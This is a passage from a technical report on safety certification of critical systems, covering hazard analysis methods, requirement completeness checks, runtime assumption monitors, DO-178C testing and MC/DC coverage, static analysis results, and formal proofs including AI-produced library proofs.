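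Engineers who analyse a system from its components upward typically consider only the dominant ways each component fails, and the FAA warns that this may not be enough to rule out a catastrophe. Its example of an obscure failure is an intermittent short circuit that prevents a monitor from detecting a fault. Exhaustive analysis of every part is not feasible for modern microcircuits, so engineers analyse blocks of circuitry by function instead. They can make up for the lost detail by assuming that every failure of a block produces the failure condition they are worried about.

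They also mostly consider one failure at a time because there are too many combinations to examine. A system with 200 failure modes has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million triples. An FMEA starts from part failures, so it misses hazards that arise when no part fails. For example, the voltage threshold that is too high for a cold hold is a wrong number in a document, and every detector is working as its maker intended.

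### HAZOP

Chemical engineers at the British company ICI developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s for pipes and vessels. A team goes through the design one flow at a time and applies a fixed set of guidewords to it, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". Later users added words about timing for electronic systems. For each combination, the team discusses what could cause the deviation and what it would lead to. Applied to the signal from a smoke detector, the session might go like this:

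| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | No signal despite smoke | Dead detector or broken wire |
| Less | Signal weaker than expected | Cold hold keeps it below 2.5 volts |
| More | Signal stronger than expected | Dust from the cargo |
| Late | Signal rises too slowly | Tall containers hold back the smoke |
| Other than | Signal has another source | Mist from damp cargo |

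The guideword "less" leads the team to find the threshold mistake only if someone in the room knows how detectors behave in the cold, because guidewords suggest deviations but don't explain the physics behind them. The team also works from a drawing, so it has no reason to discuss a flow that the drawing leaves out.

### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a more recent method from Nancy Leveson's group at MIT. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* bases it on the premise that unsafe interactions between components can cause accidents even when no component has failed. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards to prevent, draw the system as controllers that send commands and receive feedback, identify which commands would be unsafe, and work out scenarios in which each unsafe command could occur.

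*Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, a presentation that draws on Leveson's work, lists four ways a command can be hazardous. The controller may fail to give a command that safety requires, give an unsafe one, give a potentially safe one too early or too late, or stop one too soon or continue it too long. For the command that opens the gas valve, the corresponding hazards are a fire with no release of gas, a release while somebody is in the hold, a release after the fire has grown too large, and a valve that closes with half the gas still in the bottle.

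The analysts then work out why a controller would do such a thing. Often its internal picture of the situation is wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold for landing. The vibration produces a touchdown signal, so the computer registers that the craft is on the ground and disables the thruster in mid-air.

In the fire system, STPA might lead the analysts to examine the air-conditioning. Suppose its controller increases the airflow through the hold whenever the hold gets warm. In a fire, the extra airflow would blow the extinguishing gas out, even though both controllers meet their requirements. An FMEA would not list this hazard, because no component has failed. An STPA would list it only if the analysts had included the air-conditioning in their diagram of the system.

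STPA does not produce failure rates, so it cannot replace the fault tree's calculations. Its final step also depends heavily on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly because new practitioners get stuck and partly to help reviewers find gaps. A later section covers experiments that compare what analysts find with these methods.

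### Approximate searches of what a system can reach

Rushby regards fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP as approximate versions of a single search. Let Reach be the set of all states that the system and its surroundings can get into, and H the set of hazardous states. The design is safe if the two have nothing in common:

Reach ∩ H = ∅

An FMEA works forwards from a broken part, and a fault tree works backwards from a state in H. A HAZOP team starts from a deviation between these two points and looks for both its causes and its consequences, but none of the three methods covers every path.

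Hazard analysis approximates in two ways, with different risks. Grouping circumstances into hazards takes effort and causes some false alarms, but is otherwise safe if each group includes every harmful case. Leaving paths unexplored can leave a hazard undetected. For example, when an analyst finds no route from a single failure to an accident, the result supports the design claim for single failures but not for pairs of failures.

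If engineers write the design as a formal model, a computer can search every path through it. Suppose each of three detectors is working, dead or stuck on, and the controller, valve and bottle each either work or don't. That makes 3³ × 2³ = 216 combinations, which a laptop can check immediately. In 2007 Rushby noted significant progress by several groups in automating safety analysis on such models. However, the search covers only what is in the model, so it would miss any hazard involving the air-conditioning, which this model leaves out.

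### Common causes

The fault tree's figure of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for two failed detectors came from multiplying their separate probabilities, which is valid only if the detectors fail independently. If an applicant cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA counts the set as a single failure. No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, so the applicant may then have to redesign the system.

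Applicants use three studies to look for shared causes of failure. In a zonal safety analysis, engineers check each area of the aeroplane for what sits next to what. They might find that the wires from all three detectors run in one bundle beside a hot duct, or that a mechanic reaching for a pump has to lean on the bundle. In a particular risk analysis, they trace everything that could be damaged by events outside the systems concerned, such as bird strikes, burst tyres, lightning, leaking fluids and fire. A fire in the hold, for example, might burn through the detector wires before enough smoke reaches the detectors. A common mode analysis covers errors that redundant parts share, including mistakes in specification, manufacture and maintenance.

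The voltage threshold is an error of that sort. All three detectors give a weak signal in the cold, so they fail together. If the hold is cold enough on one flight in ten, and fires are as likely on those flights as on others, the rate of uncontrolled fires rises to 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. This is nearly fifty times the earlier result and outside even the factor of three that the FAA allows. The arithmetic in the original calculation was correct, but it omitted one event, a hold cold enough to make all three detectors fail.

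### How a certifier can test for completeness

A certifier who receives all these analyses still has to judge whether the applicant has overlooked anything. Four tests are available, and a computer can do part of each:

| Test | A computer can check | People must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts have considered every function with every type of failure in every phase | Whether any box in the grid is empty | Whether the grid has the right rows and the entries are true |
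| Every combination of input and state has one defined response | Whether there are gaps or conflicts | Whether the responses are safe and the inputs are the right ones |
| The argument lists every assumption, and somebody has challenged it | Whether a formal proof uses an unlisted assumption | Whether the assumptions are true |
| Every recorded objection has an answer | Whether each record is filled in and closed | Whether the answers are good and anyone raised the serious objections |

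The functional hazard assessment (FHA) produces a grid of functions, types of failure and phases from loading to maintenance. For the fire system, three functions, four types of failure and seven phases give 84 boxes. A spreadsheet can find an empty box, but not a row that nobody listed. The FAA states that completeness here "requires experienced engineering judgment", and it wants applicants to involve all the relevant engineering groups and consult the authority early.

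**Requirements with gaps and conflicts.** The check on responses is much more mechanical. For a given state, let g₁, …, gₙ be the conditions under which the requirements prescribe an action. The requirements are complete for that state if every situation satisfies at least one condition, and consistent if no situation satisfies two conditions that call for different actions.

Suppose each of the three detectors can report smoke, no smoke or a fault, which gives 27 combinations. One rule opens the valve if at least two detectors report smoke. Another keeps it shut if at least two report no smoke. Each rule covers seven combinations, so thirteen have no defined response, such as one report of smoke, one of no smoke and one fault. An engineer might fill the gap with a rule that keeps the valve shut and alerts the crew whenever any detector reports a fault. But when two detectors report smoke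 and the third reports a fault, the rules now require the valve to be both open and shut. A computer can instantly find both the gap and the conflict, which a tired reviewer could miss.

In the 1990s Mats Heimdahl and Leveson automated this kind of check and tried it on the requirements for TCAS II, the equipment on airliners that warns pilots about nearby aircraft and advises them to climb or descend. They analysed the written conditions directly instead of generating every reachable state, which made the check manageable for a large specification. Among other things, they found that an early version of the requirements allowed the sensitivity level, which governs how early the equipment gives its warnings, to change from 4 to either 2 or 5 under identical conditions. At level 2 the equipment gives no advice to climb or descend, so two manufacturers could both have followed the requirements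 and built units that behaved very differently in the same encounter. Researchers at the University of Washington later used another method to search the requirements for every conflict of this kind, and *Deterministic transitions*, from their slides, reports that they found the same case.

Automated checks can also produce false alarms. The conditions "x − y is more than 1,200" and "x is less than y + 1,200" can never both be true, but a tool that treats each as a yes-or-no symbol, without doing the algebra, will report a conflict between them. If most reports are false, engineers spend their time ruling them out and may dismiss a real one. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, by Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, describes a related technique from the US Naval Research Laboratory for requirements written as tables, which also detects circular definitions.

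Passing the check doesn't make requirements safe. A specification that keeps the valve shut whatever the detectors report is perfectly complete and consistent.

The FAA expects applicants to identify and justify the assumptions behind an analysis. Applicants can draw on experience with similar systems if they allow for differences in design, use and environment. Where they cannot validate a critical assumption, they should add margin or show that the conclusion would still hold if the assumption were somewhat wrong. For instance, if an applicant cannot confirm that smoke reaches the detectors within a minute, it could show that the extinguishing gas would still control a fire detected after three minutes.

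Writing the argument as a formal proof helps here, because a proof checker rejects any step that depends on something unstated. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin thought formal logic was a poor model of practical reasoning. His own account of argument, which has influenced safety cases, includes "rebuttals" as a separate element, meaning the circumstances that would undermine a conclusion. Rushby would turn these into further assumptions and cases within the proof. He argued that uncertainty in certification is mostly about unknown facts and, unlike disagreement about ethics or beauty, gives no reason to abandon logic.

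**Defeaters.** Many writers on safety cases nevertheless keep objections as separate entries and call them defeaters. A fault tree shows events that could lead to a hazard, whereas a defeater is a reason to doubt the argument itself, such as unreliable evidence or a step that doesn't follow. For the fire system, one defeater would be that the gas was tested on burning luggage but not on burning lithium batteries.

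In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that people record defeaters, or objections, inconsistently and often without the context a later reviewer needs. They turned 16 criteria for a good record into a standard card. Among other things, the card records where the objection came from, what it assumes, which part of the system it affects and what risk remains after the remedy. It also records the reasons for dismissing an objection, so a certifier can examine them.

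One card contains a challenge to the claim that a drone flying beyond its pilot's sight reliably detects nearby aircraft. The argument for the claim was that combined radio position reports, radar and a camera would make up for each other's weaknesses. In glare or broken cloud, the sensors gave conflicting readings, and the drone alternated between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. The proposed remedy is to keep the camera from pointing too near the sun, but according to the card, some airframes can't use this remedy and some risk of missing an aircraft remains.

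The card also shows that a completed form guarantees little. It gives the problem's frequency as 15 per cent of 100 missions, bases the problem's severity on two of eight test flights, and treats delays of more than 1.5 seconds as breaches of a two-second limit. It does not explain how these figures fit together. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which an applicant records many minor objections and leaves out the serious ones. They have tried the cards on a drone and on a molecular device for uses such as drug delivery, but have not yet studied how other people use them.

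All four tests are complete only relative to a model of the world. A certifier can confirm that the applicant has covered every function, input, assumption or objection on a list, but the list itself may be incomplete. Rushby gives an example from jet engines. The doors of a thrust reverser redirect the exhaust to slow an aircraft after landing, and if the engine delivers more than idle thrust while they are unlatched, the exhaust could blow them off. The reverser's computer therefore needs to send the engine's computer a signal requesting idle thrust. Someone who studied only the two computers and their messages could verify every exchange without discovering that this signal was missing, because finding the omission requires a model that includes the doors and the exhaust.

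### Roads and other open environments

Much of aviation's model is agreed in advance. The FAA publishes accepted probabilities for outside conditions, such as one flight in a hundred for a crosswind above 20 knots. Roads are less orderly, and no authority has a list of everything that can happen on one. Developers of automated vehicles therefore let the vehicle drive itself only within an operational design domain, the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. The domain may include limits on weather, time of day, type of road and traffic.

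Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, derived such a domain for a car that parks itself. They started from abilities the car needs, such as detecting an obstacle, and linked each to the conditions it depends on, such as light and weather. They then used a fault tree to trace a hazard, a collision with a pedestrian hidden behind an object, back to measurable quantities. They set limits on those quantities and refined the limits with rules that a program learned from simulated drives.

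Their printed example of the learned rules would fail the check that Heimdahl and Leveson applied to TCAS II. With visibility of one kilometre, modest vehicle lighting, a high enough sun and no rain, one rule puts a car travelling at 60 km/h outside the domain and another puts it inside. The rules don't classify a dry day with ten kilometres of visibility. These are probably presentation faults that would be easy to fix, but they show that writing a domain in precise numbers doesn't make it complete, and that a mechanical check would take little effort.

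When a domain excludes some conditions, the developer still needs to show that the car can handle meeting them. If the car may not drive in thick fog, for example, the developer needs to show that it can recognise fog and stop safely when fog comes down mid-journey. The domain also still contains situations that nobody has thought of.

ISO 21448:2022 sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Known scenarios that are not hazardous need no further work. For known hazardous ones, developers improve the design or narrow the operating domain, then test the result. The difficult group is the hazardous scenarios that nobody yet knows about. Developers search for them by driving on real roads, randomly varying simulations and studying incidents. If they discover, for example, that a low sun behind a cyclist prevents the car from braking, the scenario moves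 into the known hazardous group. The standard calls a detail like the low sun a triggering condition.

The aim is to make both hazardous groups acceptably small, since nobody can show that the unknown group is empty or count its members. The claim that the unknown group is small is based on new surprises having become rare over a long period of searching, so it is a statistical claim with the same limits as one based on test hours.

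UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case but doesn't set a particular road test or pass mark. It contains long lists of topics, hazards and common mistakes for the developer to address, and allows some departures if the developer gives a reason. An independent assessor then examines the case. The lists work rather like HAZOP guidewords, except that they come from what other developers have overlooked. They can remind a team to consider pedestrians in unusual clothing, but they can't include hazards that nobody has discovered yet. UL 4600 therefore also requires developers to define measurements that would show if a claim in the safety case is false once the vehicle is in use.

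### Monitoring assumptions in service

In 2008, Rushby proposed a similar approach for aircraft, using monitors, small programs that check during operation whether each assumption in the safety argument still holds. He observed that accidents seldom occurred within the conditions designers had anticipated, and expected most software failures to come from violated assumptions. An assumption may be wrong from the start or become false later, as when airlines begin to carry lithium batteries. If the safety argument lists its assumptions in a formal language, existing tools can turn them into monitors.

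A violated assumption isn't always dangerous, because the argument may not depend on it at that moment. A suitable response might be to start a repair or just to record the violation. In the fire system, a temperature sensor could alert the crew when the hold becomes too cold for the detectors to work as assumed.

Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify For The Unexpected?*, acknowledged that some assumptions are hard to monitor. On a Boeing 777 near Perth in 2005, a unit that supplied motion data restarted while two of its accelerometers were faulty. Its restart procedure assumed that at most one would be, and the autopilot then reacted to essentially random data. A monitor for that assumption would have had to identify the faulty accelerometers. Identifying faulty components is not always possible, which is why fault-tolerant systems are hard to design.

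One alternative is to monitor for anything unusual. Engineers record how the software behaves during testing, and a monitor raises an alarm when its behaviour in service departs from that record. The monitor needs no list of assumptions, so it could catch a contingency that nobody foresaw. But it also raises alarms in harmless situations that the tests left out. Rushby suggested logging those cases to show where testing was incomplete.

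He thought monitoring the software's detailed requirements would achieve little, because certified software nearly always meets them. He preferred to monitor properties taken from the safety analysis of the whole system. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel while there was plenty in other tanks. The computer controlling the pumping gave the right commands but could not transmit them, and the backup did not take over. The root of the problem was faulty requirements, so the software would have passed a check against them.

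A monitor can detect that something bad has happened, but not that something good will never happen, because it could always happen later. A requirement such as "the pumps will eventually run" therefore needs a deadline before a monitor can detect a violation. If the pumps must run at least once an hour, the monitor can detect a violation as soon as an hour passes without them running. For the fire system, the equivalent requirement is that the valve opens within ten seconds of two smoke reports.

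Monitors also depend on assumptions. In 1997 the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a violent upset when their displays went blank. The display system had reset itself because it measured a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second, which its designers considered implausible, although the aircraft really was rolling that fast. Rushby therefore wanted decisions about recovery to take account of the whole aircraft. He also pointed out that diagnosis need only be precise enough to choose a response. One NASA system for jet engines had four possible responses: do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down, or discharge its fire extinguisher.

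His more ambitious idea was to move part of certification into operation. The modest version applies to configuration, the settings that determine which programs an aircraft's shared computers run and with how much memory. These settings could already fill 50,000 lines in 2007. There may be many possible configurations, and testing them all in advance is hard. A program could instead check the one configuration that somebody is about to install, using the same formal analysis that a certifier would have used at design time.

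In the bolder version, software works out safe actions during operation. Rushby described this as a game in which the controller looks for a strategy that keeps the system safe whatever its surroundings do. He argued that the result could be more credible than analysis at design time, because the controller needs to consider only the states it can reach from its present one, perhaps only for a short time ahead, while designers must anticipate every future state. The computation is very demanding, though, and he did not want runtime methods to replace the usual analysis before approval.

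Only automated calculations can move in this way. The certifier would still have to decide beforehand whether the models describe the real components and surroundings. For example, a runtime checker for the fire system could reject every plan that leaves the valve shut during a fire. But if its model assumes that the gas puts out any fire, the checker will also approve opening the valve for a hold full of burning lithium batteries, even though the gas may not put them out.

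## Reviews, tests and proofs as evidence that the implementation is correct

Hazard analysis gives the applicant a list of requirements for each component. The methods for showing that the software meets them are better established than those for finding hazards, because reviewers and testers can compare the code with written requirements.

### What DO-178C requires

Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle* reports that 43 of DO-178C's 71 objectives concern verification, the checking of finished work.

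Many of these checks depend on traceability, a record that links every software requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it. In the cargo-fire controller, the requirement to switch on the valve output might link to twenty lines of code and eight tests. Reviewers can trace requirements to code to find any that the programmers forgot to implement. They can also trace code back to requirements to find code that has none, which is either unnecessary or the product of a derived requirement that nobody recorded.

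For some objectives, someone other than the author has to do the check. A programmer who misreads "at least two detectors" as "more than two" will probably write a test that expects the valve to stay shut when two detectors report smoke, and the incorrect code will pass it. Rapita Systems counts 33 objectives that require an independent check at Level A, 21 at B, 8 at C and 5 at D, though published counts differ by a few.

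Levels A and B differ more in how much independence they require than in their number of objectives. Level A adds only two objectives, a stricter measure of test coverage and a check on any machine instructions the compiler added that don't correspond to anything in the source code.

Developers must also keep the requirements, code, tests and results under configuration control, so that anyone can tell which version of the program each result belongs to. If the tests pass on Monday and a programmer changes the voltage threshold on Tuesday, Monday's results no longer apply to the program that will fly.

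Under an agreement with the FAA, NASA's Explicate '78 project wrote out the argument for safety that DO-178C leaves implicit.

### Modified condition/decision coverage

The stricter measure at Level A is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is a point where the program chooses what to do, and its conditions are the yes-or-no facts the choice depends on. The tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself.

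Take a simpler fire controller with two smoke sensors and a switch in the cockpit. Its rule is "discharge if (sensor A and sensor B) or manual switch". The three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Sensor A | Sensor B | Manual switch | Discharge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTF | Smoke | Smoke | Off | Yes |
| FTF | No smoke | Smoke | Off | No |
| TFF | Smoke | No smoke | Off | No |
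| TFT | Smoke | No smoke | On | Yes |

TTF and FTF differ only in sensor A and have different outcomes, so sensor A can change the outcome by itself. TTF and TFF show the same for sensor B, and TFF and TFT show it for the switch. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so 21 tests might be enough for a decision with 20 conditions, which has more than a million combinations.

Level B requires only that tests make each decision evaluate to both true and false, which TTF and FTF do. A program that ignored the manual switch would pass those two tests but fail TFT.

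The four tests can miss a dangerous mistake. Suppose the programmer treats the switch as a toggle that reverses the sensors' result. The program passes all four tests with full coverage, but when both sensors report smoke and a pilot presses the switch, the valve stays shut. Of the 256 possible rules for three yes-or-no inputs, 16 agree with the requirement on these four tests.

Rushby found the purpose of MC/DC, a demanding test, unclear. The most obvious of three possibilities is thorough testing of the code. MC/DC may also force developers to write detailed requirements, because they must derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. Nobody could derive the test TFT from the requirement "release the gas if there is a fire" alone, because it doesn't mention a switch. Developers who want full coverage therefore need requirements with nearly the same branches as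 the code. Some certification experts told Rushby that this was the real benefit.

The remaining purpose is to find code that no requirement calls for. For example, tests drawn from the airliner's requirements would never run the maintenance mode in the second-hand fire controller, and the coverage report would show the gap. Somebody has to remove the code or justify keeping it, because code that looks unreachable may run in circumstances that the requirements don't address.

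These purposes matter when an applicant proposes a substitute, which the guidelines allow if it satisfies the intent of the objective. A tool that generated tests directly from the code could achieve full coverage with little effort. But it would also run the maintenance mode, which would remove the gap from the coverage report, and it would achieve the same coverage even if the requirements were vague.

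MC/DC cannot reveal a missing requirement. It measures how thoroughly tests exercise the existing code, so it can expose surplus code that no test reaches, but not a condition that was never written. Suppose the requirements omit the rule that the controller must not release gas while the cargo door is open and a loader may be inside. The programmer has no reason to read the door sensor, so the code contains no condition for it, and the testers have no requirement that calls for a test with the door open. All four tests pass with full coverage, and every requirement traces to code and tests, but the loader can still suffocate.

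### The static analysis of Level A and Level B code

In 2007, Rushby cited a study that cast doubt on the value of the extra testing at Level A, German and Mooney's *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (2001). It reported significant numbers of anomalies in both Level A and Level B avionics software, with no discernible difference between the rates. German's later article, *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003), gives figures.

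Static analysis means examining a program without running it. The simplest form checks for variables that the program reads before setting them. More demanding forms work out, path by path, how the outputs depend on the inputs, so that a person can compare the result with the specification. German, who worked for the defence research company QinetiQ, described the British Ministry of Defence's experience of applying these methods to aircraft software. The systems ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines of code and included flight control, engine control, anti-icing and brakes.

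The aircraft was the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport, according to *Autonomous Vehicles and "Hacking" Threats* (Daniels, 2014), a post to a system safety mailing list. Daniels led one of the analysis teams at Lloyd's Register. Lloyd's Register and another firm, Aerosystems, each analysed about half of the Level A and Level B code in the mid-1990s, but left out the lower levels because of the cost. For the code in Ada, C and assembler, the Lloyd's Register analysts used MALPAS, a British tool that translates a program into the tool's own notation before analysing it.

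German reported the following numbers of anomalies per thousand lines:

| Language | Worst program | Average | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5, automatically generated |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| PL/M | | 20 | |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8, automatically generated |
| Lucol | | 12.5 | |
| SPARK, a restricted form of Ada | | 4 | |

About 1 per cent of the anomalies had safety implications. At the average rate for Ada, a program of 100,000 lines would contain 2,500 anomalies, of which about 25 could affect safety.

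German gives no separate rates for the two levels, so readers cannot judge how similar they were. He concludes that even the most extensive testing leaves anomalies that static analysis can find. Rushby suggests instead that suppliers might use the same process and equally detailed requirements for both levels, and only add more tests at Level A. If most of the benefit comes from preparing detailed requirements, similar anomaly rates would be unsurprising.

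Daniels (2019) raised a more damaging objection in *Thorough Test Suite?*, that most of the software had not yet been through DO-178B verification when the analysts examined it. He blamed the schedule, which had forced the teams to start before the code had been tested. The teams also sorted anomalies into about seven categories, from defects that could cause a catastrophe to spelling mistakes in documents.

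Daniels personally analysed the program with 500 anomalies per thousand lines, the worst figure in the table. Its code didn't match its design, and its design didn't match its requirements. He later heard that the supplier had never written safety-critical software before and had given the job to a single contractor. The engineer checking the software for the FAA rejected it during certification, and Lockheed bought the part from another company.

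Daniels was recalling work from more than twenty years earlier, and he accepted that some of the software might have completed verification. Even so, his account removes most of the support for German's conclusion about testing. If developers had not yet run the extra Level A tests on most programs, the anomaly rates cannot show whether those tests work. The study therefore gives a certifier no good reason to consider the tests either worthless or worth their cost.

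The differences between languages are better supported, and Daniels agreed that they were real on average. But there was only one SPARK program, and suppliers varied so much that the best C program had fewer anomalies per line than the average Ada program. Skilled teams may also choose safer languages, which could explain part of the difference.

German's most useful result for a certifier may be that manual code review found about 60 per cent of all the anomalies detected, more than any other technique. Nobody knows how many anomalies every technique missed. Analysts also still find problems in safety-critical software that has already been certified. *Experience with static analysis* (Stroud, 2026) describes the kinds of issues that Stroud's company, Adelard, encounters when it applies static analysis tools to such software, and compares the work to looking for needles in haystacks.

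### What a formal proof establishes

A test shows what a program does with one set of inputs, and a formal proof covers every input that its assumptions allow. Suppose the fire controller counts how long it has detected smoke, in tenths of a second, and keeps the valve open while the count is at least 30. The count is stored in one byte, which can hold numbers from 0 to 255. After 25.6 seconds of smoke, the count returns to zero and the valve closes for three seconds during a fire.

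A test with 2.9 seconds of smoke and another with 3.1 seconds would fully cover the decision but miss this fault. To prove the code correct, an analyst writes down what must be true after each step and works backwards. The count must be at most 255 after the program adds one, so it must be at most 254 before. Nothing in the program guarantees this, so the proof fails. If the programmer changes the code to add one only while the count is below 30, the proof succeeds for smoke of any duration.

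In Rushby's terms, such a proof supports an unconditional claim. A certifier might be 95 per cent confident in the analysis, but the claim it supports is that the count never overflows, rather than that it overflows rarely. He thought this would make proofs easier to combine with other evidence and let testers concentrate on the assumptions behind the proofs.

The first of those assumptions is that the specification is correct. A proof shows only that the program does what the specification requires (P, M ⊢ S), so it would not reveal the fire controller's mistaken 2.5-volt threshold.

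A proof about source code holds for the running program only if the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, also works correctly. German warned that static analysis of the source does not show that the compiled code is correct. Analysts can compare the source with the compiled code by hand, or developers can use a compiler that has been proved correct. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites CompCert, a C compiler dating from 2005, as evidence that a realistic compiler can be proved correct. A third option is to write the proof about the machine instructions themselves.

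The proof relies on a mathematical description of the processor. If the real chip has a design fault, or overheats in a way the description leaves out, the proof doesn't apply. So engineers still need to test the program on the actual machine.

Accepting a proof also means trusting the program that checks it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that this is a small risk, since a checker is a small program that can itself be verified. If an AI model writes nonsense, the checker will reject it and the model can try again. But Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that the proof language Lean has had bugs. Programmers have written Lean's core checker several times in different languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another.

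### Credit for proofs, and the tools behind them

According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE approved a revision of DO-178B in December 2004, and the committee's tasks included guidance on particular methods. The guidance on formal methods became DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C that lets applicants use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests.

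To earn this credit, the applicant needs a notation with a precise mathematical meaning and a sound method, meaning one that never reports a property as proved when it could be false. The applicant must also justify every assumption. If the proof concerns source code and the applicant wants to drop tests of the compiled program, the applicant must show that compilation preserves the property. Some tests on the target computer remain compulsory.

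A proof doesn't run the code, so there is no test coverage to measure. DO-333 replaces coverage with separate objectives. The applicant must show that the analysis covers each requirement completely and that the set of requirements is complete, and must look for unintended data flows and for code that no requirement needs. Where applicants use proof, this resolves much of Rushby's complaint about the unclear intent of MC/DC, because DO-333 states the purposes that coverage had served. People still have to judge whether the requirements are complete, and they can do so only from their own understanding of what the system is for.

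Applicants must also justify their trust in the tools. Under DO-330, the companion document on tool qualification, a tool needs qualifying if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. A compiler normally doesn't need qualifying because developers test the program it produces. A tool that writes Level A code could introduce a fault into the aircraft if nobody checks that code, so the evidence for the tool must be nearly as rigorous as for the airborne software. A proof tool can at worst fail to detect an existing fault, so its requirements under DO-330 are less strict.

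In *Scientific Certification*, Rushby suggested that tool diversity might be an alternative to qualification. An applicant would run two independently written tools and compare their results, much as Lean's users can do with its several checkers. This protects against a bug in one tool, but not against a wrong assumption given to both.

### From seL4 to 123 libraries

For decades, the main objection to proof was its cost. German estimated that one person could prove about five lines of code per day, and that a military aircraft has around 500,000 lines of safety-critical code. At that rate, proving all of it would take about 450 person-years. Less rigorous static analysis of a whole aircraft cost under $13 million.

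The best-known proof of a complete system is that of seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Its developers needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about two lines of code per person per working day. The original proof showed that the C code meets its specification, assuming that the compiler, the hardware, some hand-written machine code and the start-up code were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors.

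In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use for jobs such as decompressing files. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, did the work. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that the proofs came to 180 million lines. That averages nearly 1.5 million lines per library, far more than any reviewer could read, so confidence in the proofs depends on the proof checker, Rocq.

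Fuzz tests feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. Claude turned such tests into mathematical specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. There are roughly 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so fuzzing could never try them all.

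The proofs concern compiled code for RISC-V processors, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина reported in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* that they still depend on mathematical models of the processor and of the Linux operating system, and cover only programs that do one thing at a time and contain all their own code. Claude also found and repaired faults along the way. One was a counter that could fall below zero and cause the program to write outside its own memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory, which helps to explain why years of fuzzing had missed it.

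The two projects proved different things, so their costs are not directly comparable. The seL4 proof covers what the kernel should do, while the library proofs rule out only certain failures. An image decoder that turned every photograph into a black square could still be free of those failures, and a fire controller that ignored its detectors could be proved never to crash.

A stronger specification would close part of that gap, but a person has to supply or at least approve it. In a separate experiment, Anthropic gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the source code of four open-source projects containing 21 known logic bugs, which are violations of rules the program should follow. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that the model found eight of them by informal proof when it had to infer the rules from the code, and all 21 when the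 researchers supplied the rules. With ordinary code review, it found 11 without the supplied rules and 20 with them.

Inferring intended behaviour from code is a particular problem when the code faithfully implements a mistake. A model that reads "2.5 volts" in the fire controller can reasonably treat the number as intended, because the facts about cold holds that would show it to be wrong aren't in the program. In *Cyber Defence*, Metz makes the general point that somebody must first write down how an application should behave, and that designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

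Making proofs less work could still help indirectly with the design claim. Engineers could spend less time checking code and more time on hazards, and could prove a program again whenever they change a requirement. Making it easier to repeat a proof matters because proofs need upkeep. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) describes SPARK code that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The code was unchanged and still correct, but the latest version of the proof tool could no longer complete the proof. He expected the repair to take several days and gave it to an AI agent, which he found effective because the code already contained its specification and much of the reasoning.

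### Separate evidence for nuclear shutdown software

Two nuclear regulators decided that good development records and successful tests were not enough for software that shuts down a reactor. Each reactor at Ontario Hydro's Darlington station has two independent shutdown systems. Earlier Canadian stations had used relays to decide when to shut down, but Darlington used computers that compared readings such as pressure and neutron levels with set limits. By the late 1980s the programs had passed many tests, but the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, was not convinced that they were correct.

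On the advice of the computer scientist David Parnas, the company prepared new evidence. One group wrote the requirements as tables that gave the required output for every combination of conditions. Another worked from the code and wrote tables of what each piece of the program did. A third group then showed, step by step, that the two sets of tables agreed. Such a comparison would have exposed the toggle mistake in the fire controller, because the requirements table has a row for two smoke reports with the switch on, and the code's table would give a different output for that row.

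The regulator let the station start up around 1990 but required the company to redesign the software later to make it easier to maintain. The method was also used outside nuclear power. Daniels recalled that Lockheed specified the C-130J's mission computer software in Parnas's tables and wrote it in SPARK, and this was the program with only four anomalies per thousand lines.

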